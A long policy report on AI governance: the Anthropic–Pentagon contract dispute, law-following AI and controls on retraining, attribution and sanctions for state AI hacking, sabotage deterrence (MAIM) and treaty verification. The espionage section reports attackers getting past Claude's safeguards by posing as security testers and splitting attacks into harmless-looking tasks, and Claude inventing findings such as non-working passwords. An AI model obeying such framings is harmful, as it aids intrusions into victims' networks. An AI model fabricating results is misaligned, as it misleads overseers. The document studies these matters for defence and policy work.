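Inspectors general can question staff and read classified files, but the defence secretary can legally stop an investigation by his department's inspector general on national-security grounds, as long as he informs Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed that inspector general and more than a dozen others without giving Congress the required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but didn't reinstate them.

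### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to restrain its own government through a contract. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

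Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". Anthropic's restrictions on these uses were only contractual promises. The company couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do, and it couldn't alter or shut down a model after delivery, so the Pentagon could have broken the contract secretly.

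On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If the company refused, he threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, which would let the department exclude it from sensitive systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

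Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

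Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims on 27 August. One of the laws, Section 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic didn't fit that description. She also held that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. In her view, the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but it couldn't ban its contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

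On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the ruling as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

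Judge Karen Henderson warned in dissent that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones. National Law Review adds that a software company might qualify for designation merely because it can push out updates or cut off a customer who doesn't pay.

The two laws differ, but the courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had removed Anthropic over the contract, not over Anthropic's public statements. The timing partly supports this, because Hegseth tied his threat to the contract two days before Amodei publicly refused. But Michael's memorandum justifying the designation listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, which supports Lin's contrary view. The dispute probably began over the contract, and the government probably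 punished Anthropic more harshly because of the publicity.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later the court still hadn't decided, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, predicted that it would grant the request. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The appeals ruling doesn't bar Claude from the rest of the federal government. The June export letter on Anthropic's newer models was a separate matter.

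### Who should decide

The government argues that voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that officials accountable to the public must decide how to fight, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call it in real time to request an exception to either restriction. If so, a commander under missile attack might have had to wait for the company to respond.

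Anthropic replies that it never wanted to approve operations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". On this view, if a company won't sell its product for one purpose, the government is still free to pursue that purpose with someone else's product.

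Anthropic's argument is convincing as long as the government has a good alternative. The government had several in February, since Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The argument would be much weaker if only one company made a model that the country needed for its defence, or if a restriction took effect in the middle of an operation. Even then, the government would have a reason to regulate or replace the supplier, but not to punish it for criticising officials.

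The phrase "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard because the government's own lawyers would usually decide what was lawful. Courts can correct them only if a case arises, which may never happen if a programme is secret.

Suppliers can't be relied on to restrain the government either. A government can usually replace a company that refuses, as when OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The next company's restrictions may also be bad ones. An executive might refuse to let the army use his company's AI to protect an election because of which candidate he prefers. It would be better for Congress to write the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law, so that they bind every supplier and voters can change them.

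### When the leader controls the enforcers

Suppose a president loses an election and orders a defence agency to use AI agents to find and detain the legislators who are due to certify the result. He appointed the head of the agency, the attorney general and the senior generals, and none of them will stop him. Any protection therefore has to work without their help.

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan, Tay and Winter, 2025) argues that developers should design AI agents to refuse orders that break important laws, and that governments should use only such agents in their most sensitive work. The paper calls agents that would break the law for their users "AI henchmen". Unlike a human soldier or official, an agent that cares only about its user's wishes doesn't fear prosecution. The paper proposes giving AI agents legal duties without giving them rights.

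In the example, a law-following agent should refuse to detain the legislators. The president's lawyers might then write an opinion calling them insurrectionists. Justice Department lawyers did something similar in 2002, when they wrote opinions that allowed the CIA to torture prisoners. If the agent trusts the opinion, it will detain the legislators after all. If it ignores government lawyers whenever it disagrees, it will also obstruct honest officials on questions where the law is unclear. A reasonable compromise would be for the agent to always refuse a short list of acts, such as detaining legislators or judges without a court order, and to follow official advice on most other matters.

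The president could also split an illegal order among several AI agents, as a dishonest company splits knowledge among its staff. One agent could find home addresses, another could plan routes for police vans, and a third could draft detention forms. Testers should therefore check whether the agents recognise an illegal plan when each sees only part of it.

Retraining is the most serious threat to law-following AI, because a government that holds the weights can train away the model's refusals to break the law. Retraining takes time and requires willing engineers, one of whom might warn a judge or a journalist. Even a few days' delay could give legislators time to certify an election result.

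Disclosing the instructions given to government models might expose the plan earlier. A July 2025 executive order already encourages companies that sell language models to federal agencies to disclose the models' system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's request. The aim was to detect political bias. But companies disclose the prompts to the agency, not the public, and the order allows exceptions for national security systems.

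A president could easily defeat a rule that only requires publishing an AI's instructions, by adding a secret instruction the night before ordering arrests. A better rule would require the system to record every change automatically and send a copy to a court and to legislators from both parties. Instructions too sensitive to publish could still go to legislators with security clearances. Finding a secret loyalty would still take an audit of the model, because the loyalty is in the model's weights rather than its instructions.

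A third proposal is to spread control over several bodies, so that nobody can change a model's instructions or retrain it alone. Davidson and his co-authors recommend something similar in their study of AI-enabled coups. For example, five people might each hold a digital key, and any change would require three keys. If each keyholder had a 30% chance of giving in to the president, and they decided independently, the chance that at least three would give in would be about 16%, roughly half the risk of relying on a single keyholder.

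If, however, the president appoints two of the five keyholders, he needs only one of the other three, and the chance that at least one gives in is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. This is more than twice the 30% risk with a single independent keyholder. The legislature and the courts should therefore choose enough keyholders that their appointees alone can block a change, and the president shouldn't be able to dismiss them.

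Digital keys don't help if soldiers take over the data centre while the model is running, or if the agency switches to an open-weight model on its own machines. The law should therefore cover every model the agency uses, and let any employee who sees an unapproved model report it to the courts and the legislature without the agency's permission.

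## Answering a foreign state: attribution, sanctions, countermeasures and sabotage

A foreign government doesn't answer to another country's judges, legislators or inspectors, so if it builds, steals or uses harmful AI, the victim state has to decide who was responsible and what to do about it. The victim state needs stronger evidence to bomb a data centre, which could start a war, than to refuse an engineer a visa, where a mistake would be unfair to the engineer.

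### When a laboratory acts for the state

Attribution means showing, to a stated standard of proof, which person or state is responsible for an act. For states, international lawyers mostly rely on the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which the UN's International Law Commission drafted. Courts treat most of the articles as an accurate account of existing law, although they aren't a treaty. Under the articles, a state is responsible for an act if the act is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

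A state is responsible for what its organs do, including its ministries, armies and intelligence services, even when officials exceed their authority or disobey orders. It generally isn't responsible for what private parties do. The main exceptions are when people act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, when companies use governmental powers that the law has given them, and when the state later "acknowledges and adopts" the conduct as its own.

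Control requires much more than support. In the 1980s the United States financed and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for its own support, but not for everything the contras did (International Law Commission, 2001). For that, Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations. A tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later accepted a looser test, "overall control" of an armed group, but it was deciding a different question. In 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test for state responsibility.

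This makes a nominally private laboratory with state backing a hard case. Suppose such a laboratory steals the weights of an American model.

| What investigators can prove | Whether the theft is the state's act |
|---|---|
| Intelligence officers did the hacking | Yes, even if they exceeded their orders |
| A ministry told the laboratory to steal the model | Yes |
| The state owns the laboratory and supplies its chips | Not on that evidence alone |
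| Officials knew about the theft and did nothing | No, though the state may have breached a separate duty to prevent it |
| The army bought the stolen model afterwards | Probably not, but the state is responsible for how its army uses the model |

A government that wants to avoid responsibility can therefore fund a laboratory and make its wishes known without putting an instruction in writing. A looser test would catch more of these governments, but it would also make states responsible for companies they merely fund. The US government, for example, took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, and it wouldn't want to be responsible for everything Intel does.

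### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that someone was using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful. Its operators told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms testing their clients' defences, and split the attacks into small tasks that each looked harmless.

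Anthropic has the logs, so it is in a good position to know what Claude did. It estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, partly because the requests came at several operations a second, too fast for a human. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for between one and six hours, while a human operator spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic also reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. Anthropic might have left this out if it had only wanted to advertise Claude's abilities.

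The published evidence about China is much thinner. Anthropic describes a well-resourced and professional group that seems to have handed its access to other teams once it had the intelligence it wanted. That could describe an intelligence service or a contractor with several customers. Anthropic doesn't explain what connected the accounts to China or which part of the Chinese government was involved. "State-sponsored" isn't a legal category, and the court in the Nicaragua case found sponsorship insufficient for attribution.

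Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other companies could look for in their own records. Such traces might not have shown who was responsible, because the group relied mostly on open-source tools that anyone can download. Anthropic says it coordinated with the authorities, so officials may have seen better evidence. Anthropic could have let an independent security firm examine the logs and publish how confident the firm was about the country and, separately, about the organisation.

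The known consequences were mild. Anthropic banned the accounts, notified victims and improved its detection, and a US House committee asked the company to testify. No government appears to have publicly announced charges or sanctions over the campaign. If that is the usual result, a state that runs such a campaign risks little more than losing some accounts.

Later cases may be harder to attribute. International Business Times' *Chinese Hackers Are Putting AI On Networks They Breach* (2026) reports that, according to Google's researchers, hackers linked to China have installed AI models on cloud networks they had broken into. No AI company has logs of what those models do, so investigators must rely on whatever logs the victim's cloud provider kept.

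### What sanctions cost

Most sanctions don't require proof that the target broke international law. A state can generally choose whom it trades with and whom it admits, and lawyers call unfriendly but lawful acts of this kind "retorsion". The United States has three main types of sanctions.

| Sanction | How it works | What the target may lose | Who can mostly ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Exporters need a licence, which officials usually refuse | American chips, servers and software | A company with other suppliers or an unlisted subsidiary |
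| Asset freeze | Americans can't do business with the target, and banks block its property, including companies it owns at least half of | Bank accounts, investors and payments in dollars | An intelligence service with no assets in reach |
| Visa ban | Officials refuse entry to named people and sometimes their families | Travel, conferences and jobs in the United States | An officer who never planned to visit |

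An asset freeze is usually the most severe measure for a commercial company. The company keeps legal title to its property but can't use it, and foreign banks often close its accounts too because they don't want to lose access to dollars. The Entity List matters more to an AI developer that needs American chips, but it isn't always crippling. The Chinese developer Zhipu went on the list in January 2025 and raised more than $500 million by selling shares in Hong Kong a year later.

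Even a threat of sanctions, like the one the US Treasury Secretary made over distillation in July 2026, may worry a company's investors and customers. But a company that expects sanctions whatever it does has no reason to change its behaviour, so the government should say what the company must do to avoid sanctions or get them lifted.

### What happened to the spyware trade

Commercial spyware is the best precedent, because governments have spent years trying to restrict companies that sell hacking tools to other governments. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added two Israeli spyware companies, Candiru and Pegasus maker NSO Group, to the Entity List. In 2023 it added the Intellexa group, which sells the rival spyware Predator. In 2024 the Treasury froze the assets of Intellexa's founder and several of his associates and companies, and the State Department began banning people involved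 in misusing spyware from entering the country.

A 2019 buyout valued NSO at about $1 billion, but in 2025 an American-led group took control of the company by investing what NSO described as tens of millions of dollars. Lawsuits such as WhatsApp's and years of bad publicity also hurt NSO, so nobody can say how much of its lost value was due to the listing.

Intellexa proved more resilient to sanctions, which made its business harder but did not stop it. Researchers at the security company Recorded Future saw Predator activity fall after the sanctions and then recover, and Google reported in December 2025 that Intellexa was still exploiting previously unknown software flaws.

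A government can encourage companies to reform by showing them what will get them off a sanctions or export control list. Sandvine, whose network equipment had helped the Egyptian government monitor and censor the internet, went on the US Entity List in February 2024 and came off that October after agreeing to leave dozens of countries. In December 2025 the US Treasury unfroze the assets of three people linked to Intellexa, saying they had taken steps to separate themselves from the group. It gave few details, so other companies could learn much less from this case about what they would have to do.

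Other governments have mostly relied on voluntary rules. Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to bring states, companies and researchers together to address commercial hacking tools. In April 2025 it produced a code of practice, without penalties, under which states promise to control exports and use the tools lawfully themselves. More than 20 states supported the code, but Israel, where NSO is based, was not among the first supporters.

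Spyware companies also systematically set up subsidiaries in other countries to get around export controls, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that mapped the market from 1992 to 2024. The Israeli company QuaDream, for example, reached European customers through a subsidiary outside Israel. Founders and staff often reappeared at new companies after the old ones attracted attention. The researchers recommend tracking these people, as well as resellers and investors, instead of listing one company at a time.

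Sanctions therefore seem to have shrunk some spyware companies, but it is unclear whether they have shrunk the trade as a whole. Nobody has reliable figures for total sales, and governments that want to spy will keep paying someone for the tools. The US government weakened its own case in 2025, when its immigration agency reactivated a contract with Paragon, another spyware company founded in Israel.

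The same measures would probably work better against an AI company that needs Nvidia's chips and foreign investors than against a spyware company with a few dozen engineers. They would barely affect a laboratory inside a defence ministry, which doesn't need customers and can buy chips through intermediaries.

### Countermeasures

If sanctions aren't enough, the victim state may want to do something that international law normally forbids, such as suspending a treaty or disabling another state's servers. The law allows this as a countermeasure if the other state has already committed a wrong and the aim is to make it stop and repair the damage, not to punish it.

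Suppose a foreign military agency uses an AI system to shut down hospital computers, and investigators can prove it. Under the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the victim must do the following:

- call on the responsible state to stop and make reparation, announce any countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights first
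- keep the response proportionate to the injury
- as far as possible, choose measures that it can later reverse
- avoid force and violations of fundamental human rights
- stop once the other state has complied

The exception for urgent steps matters a great deal with AI because an attack can end before a diplomatic note arrives. International Business Times describes attackers who compromised a cloud system and then planned, built and carried out an AI-assisted campaign to steal passwords and other credentials, all in less than six hours.

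The victim could withhold a payment it owes the other state under a treaty, or temporarily cut off the servers running the attack. Shutting down the other state's hospitals would be unlawful. Destroying the only copy of the agency's model would be hard to defend as reversible unless the victim kept a copy to give back, which it may not want to do. If the attack comes through hijacked servers in a third country, the victim would need another justification for disabling them, because a countermeasure excuses a wrong only against the responsible state.

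A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong state breaks international law itself, even if the mistake was honest. Small states may lack the skills to respond, and the articles do not settle whether allies may take countermeasures on their behalf. Estonia has said that allies may do so, but France disagrees.

### Whether building a dangerous system is a wrong

The hospital attack is a fairly easy case because it did visible damage. If a state has only built a dangerous system, there may be no breach to justify a countermeasure. Under the articles, a state can't breach an obligation that doesn't bind it, and no general treaty forbids building powerful or malicious AI. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice said that the only rules limiting a state's weapons are those the state has accepted.

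Some narrower rules might apply, such as the Biological Weapons Convention. It forbids its members to develop biological weapons, so a state that trained a model as part of a weapons programme could be in breach before it had a weapon. Other states would have to prove the model's purpose, because much of the same training would also be useful to a vaccine laboratory.

A broader argument is that states must take care not to let activities on their territory seriously harm other countries. A laboratory that might lose control of its model arguably creates a risk of such harm. But under the articles, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only when the event occurs, and by then it would be too late. Lawyers can reply that states must assess serious risks beforehand, as the court has required for industrial projects that might pollute a neighbour. No court seems to have applied that duty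 to AI.

Stealing a model isn't clearly a breach of international law. Most states spy, and they disagree about whether breaking into a foreign computer merely to copy files violates sovereignty. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its companies, but this was a political promise, not a treaty.

A state can also plead necessity, even if no other state has done anything wrong. It has to show that its act was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril", and that it didn't seriously harm another state's essential interests. It can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation, which would make the plea harder for a government whose own companies were racing to build the same kind of system. The International Law Commission adds that the plea isn't meant to cover conduct that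 other rules already govern, such as the use of force.

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack or, on a broader view, an imminent one. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb, the UN Security Council unanimously condemned it. A state that bombed a data centre because of what a model might do in a year would have a similar legal problem. A treaty that banned certain AI projects would help by making them breaches of international law, but it would bind only the states that joined.

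### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Some strategists expect states to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects regardless of the law. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, set out this idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They named it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear strategy of mutual assured destruction.

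The argument starts from the claim that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at almost everything, could dominate all the others, and that no rival would accept this. If rivals can detect a bid for dominance, disable it, and convince others that they will, a state has little reason to try. The threats would escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physical strikes.

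The claim that rivals can disable such a project is probably the easiest to defend. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the largest data centres are hard to put underground, many laboratories have poor security and the supply of advanced chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists earlier sabotage of the German, Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. Those cases suggest that sabotage delays a programme but may not end it. The Stuxnet worm destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had many more a few years later, and North Korea now has nuclear weapons.

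#### Seeing the bid

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that states would often misjudge each other's progress. They can count chips and data centres, but those counts don't reveal better training methods. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised American officials in January 2025. Progress may also be too fast for spies to report in time, or spread over many laboratories. Spying for early warning looks much the same as spying to steal the technology, so it could itself raise tensions.

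False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose a state watches 20 large foreign data centres, one of which is being used in a bid for dominance. If its analysts flag 90% of real bids and wrongly flag 10% of ordinary sites, they can expect 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be real.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, and that their proposals for inspections and regular talks would reduce them. This is fair, but the stable version of MAIM then depends on cooperation that doesn't exist yet. Without it, the threat may restrain one side more than the other. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably harder to infiltrate than American ones, while *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability requires that both sides have enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage.

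#### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. For example, if dominance is worth $1 trillion to a government and a failed attempt costs $100 billion, trying is worthwhile unless sabotage has more than a 91% chance of succeeding (1,000 ÷ 1,100). If failure cost $1 trillion instead, any chance above 50% would be enough to make trying a losing bet.

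Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can help even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protection, might avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by ignoring warnings. Other states could then consider "sober next steps". But this seems to imply that the threat of sabotage isn't enough without the threat of something worse, most obviously war.

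#### Escalation

Several critics worry about this. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* notes that great powers facing such threats have sometimes started preventive wars. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues for deterrence over racing, but warns that better defences could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks impossible. States could then threaten only physical strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

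Security standards such as SL5, which keep thieves away from model weights, also make a developer harder for a rival to watch or interrupt. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. A rival could still disrupt a data centre with well-guarded weights if the centre depends on outside power and imported chips. But the rival may not believe that the security is meant only to prevent theft.

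Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters states whether or not anyone knows who did it. They also want to use early, limited sabotage to warn a state that it has crossed a line. These two claims seem hard to reconcile, because a subtle act of sabotage could pass for an ordinary fault. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on about 16,000 chips, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If the victim recognised the sabotage but didn't know who was responsible, it might retaliate against the wrong country.

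#### Red lines

Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argues that AI development has no clear line like the one in nuclear deterrence, where everyone knows when an attack has happened. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) similarly identifies a key assumption behind proposals for mutual sabotage, which is that states can recognise some level of progress and interrupt it in time to prevent smarter-than-human AI.

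Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that runs entirely without humans. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier line if necessary. It may be harder to deal with a company that keeps a few people approving the AI's decisions and claims that its research isn't fully autonomous.

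They also argue that vague lines can work. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, and nobody has taken down its power grid. But American agencies said in 2024 that Chinese hackers had spent years inside US infrastructure networks, apparently preparing for a future attack. The vague line may have deterred the attack, but it didn't deter the preparations, which are what MAIM is supposed to stop in the case of superintelligence.

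MAIM is designed for enormous projects. A military unit that adapts an open-weight model for hacking on forty servers would probably never attract a rival's attention, and destroying the servers would not remove copies of the model stored elsewhere.

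## Treaties and the detection of hidden AI programmes

A state that intends to cheat could sign a treaty banning dangerous AI projects as easily as one that intends to comply. To work against cheats, the treaty has to define the forbidden act precisely enough for an inspector to recognise it. The other members also need a good chance of discovering a violation in time to stop it, and a penalty that outweighs what the violator expects to gain.

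Inspectors would have less time to catch a hidden AI programme than most weapons programmes. A state with 29,000 chips could finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in about 100 days, so an inspector who came once a year would have roughly a one in four chance of arriving during it. Afterwards the state could keep the finished model on a few disks.

### Three arms agreements

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat director who defected to Britain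 in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

Verifying an AI treaty poses many of the same problems as verifying a ban on biological weapons. The same equipment can make vaccines or biological weapons, and the same chips can train a medical model or a hacking model. Watching a state destroy its stocks proves little, because it can regrow a pathogen from a small sample or copy a model from one disk. The main difference is that training a very large model takes a building full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which outsiders have some chance of noticing.

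Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory. The accused state can't refuse, and the executive council can block the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. No member is known to have requested one, even though the convention's investigators found that Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining in 2013. A state that requests an inspection may have to reveal its sources, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent.

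A challenge inspection would also give an AI violator time to remove a model. Under the convention, the accused state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors land before letting them into the site. A chemical plant is hard to hide in that time, but a laboratory sending data at one gigabyte a second could move a two-terabyte model elsewhere in just over half an hour and then wipe the original. Removing thousands of chips would be harder, and the empty racks would be difficult to explain.

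Nuclear safeguards depend on measuring material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for a bomb. It aims to notice within about a month if that much unirradiated material goes missing. This works well at declared sites, but before the 1991 Gulf War Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme while the agency inspected the sites it had declared. Governments responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider powers to look for undeclared activity in countries that accept it.

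Chips are the closest thing AI has to plutonium, because they are scarce, countable and very hard to make. But nobody knows the minimum computing power needed to produce a dangerous model, and better methods keep reducing it, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics. Accounting also can't track the models themselves, because a model can be copied without leaving the gap in an inventory that stolen plutonium would.

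### The talks in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose existing protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without anyone approving the strike. The person who activates it may not know what, when or where it will strike.

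The convention's review conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. A group of government experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief called the result a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote the month before.

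Around 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a new rule, including a member that is building the weapons. The supporters could write a treaty without the objectors, as governments did with landmines in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have the same gap.

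Even a binding ban would be difficult to verify. The only difference between a drone that waits for a human's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting. In peacetime, a state could show inspectors the version that waits for approval, then change the setting on the first day of a war.

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, but they did not agree to any limits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ even on the name of the talks. The United States calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China calls them the "AI Dialogue". Before the summit, President Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up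 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the announcement didn't say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still saying that the two countries were establishing the channel, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) likewise called it a proposal. The next round of the dialogue was due that month. An official who wants to rely on either arrangement should first check that it is working.

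In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two sides would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He thought a likely trigger was an AI agent breaking into websites in either country.

Such a channel is more useful for accidents than for deliberate attacks. If an American company's agent shut down a Chinese hospital by mistake, a quick call could stop Beijing from treating it as an act of war. A government that had ordered the attack would be unlikely to admit it, and might use the channel to claim that the attack was an accident. The victim could still demand through the channel that the attack stop, and a false answer might later help show who was responsible.

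### A draft agreement against superintelligence

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI wrote a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under its fifteen articles, the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

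The draft measures hardware in H100-equivalents, meaning the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
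| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned, with the same exceptions |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are very low. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about three times the maximum compute, and 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and chips, which could otherwise let developers build more capable models within the limits.

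Under the draft, members don't have to prove intent. If someone trains a model beyond the limits without permission, the training "shall be assumed" to be an attempt to build superintelligence. This is close to what Guerreschi wanted in 2016, and a government couldn't defend a secret project by saying it was meant for medicine.

Members would have 120 days to move their larger groups of chips into declared facilities, and would update a register of them every 90 days. The coalition would track new chips from the factory onward. States that didn't join would need special permission to buy chips or the equipment to make them. This partly answers Pistono and Yampolskiy's worry about a micro-state that refuses to sign, since such a state could still offer a legal refuge but would have no legal supply of hardware.

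A member that suspected a secret site could request a challenge inspection, with up to 20 allowed a year in each country. The suspected state would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours, which is much faster than under the chemical convention. In the meantime, officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, but this wouldn't stop anyone from sending a model out over a cable.

The inspection would also need the consensus of an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. If the United States suspected China, China would have to agree to be inspected, and it could also reject individual inspectors. Scher and his co-authors expect both powers to run their own intelligence operations as well, which would help. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is still better, because a suspected state can't block an inspection alone.

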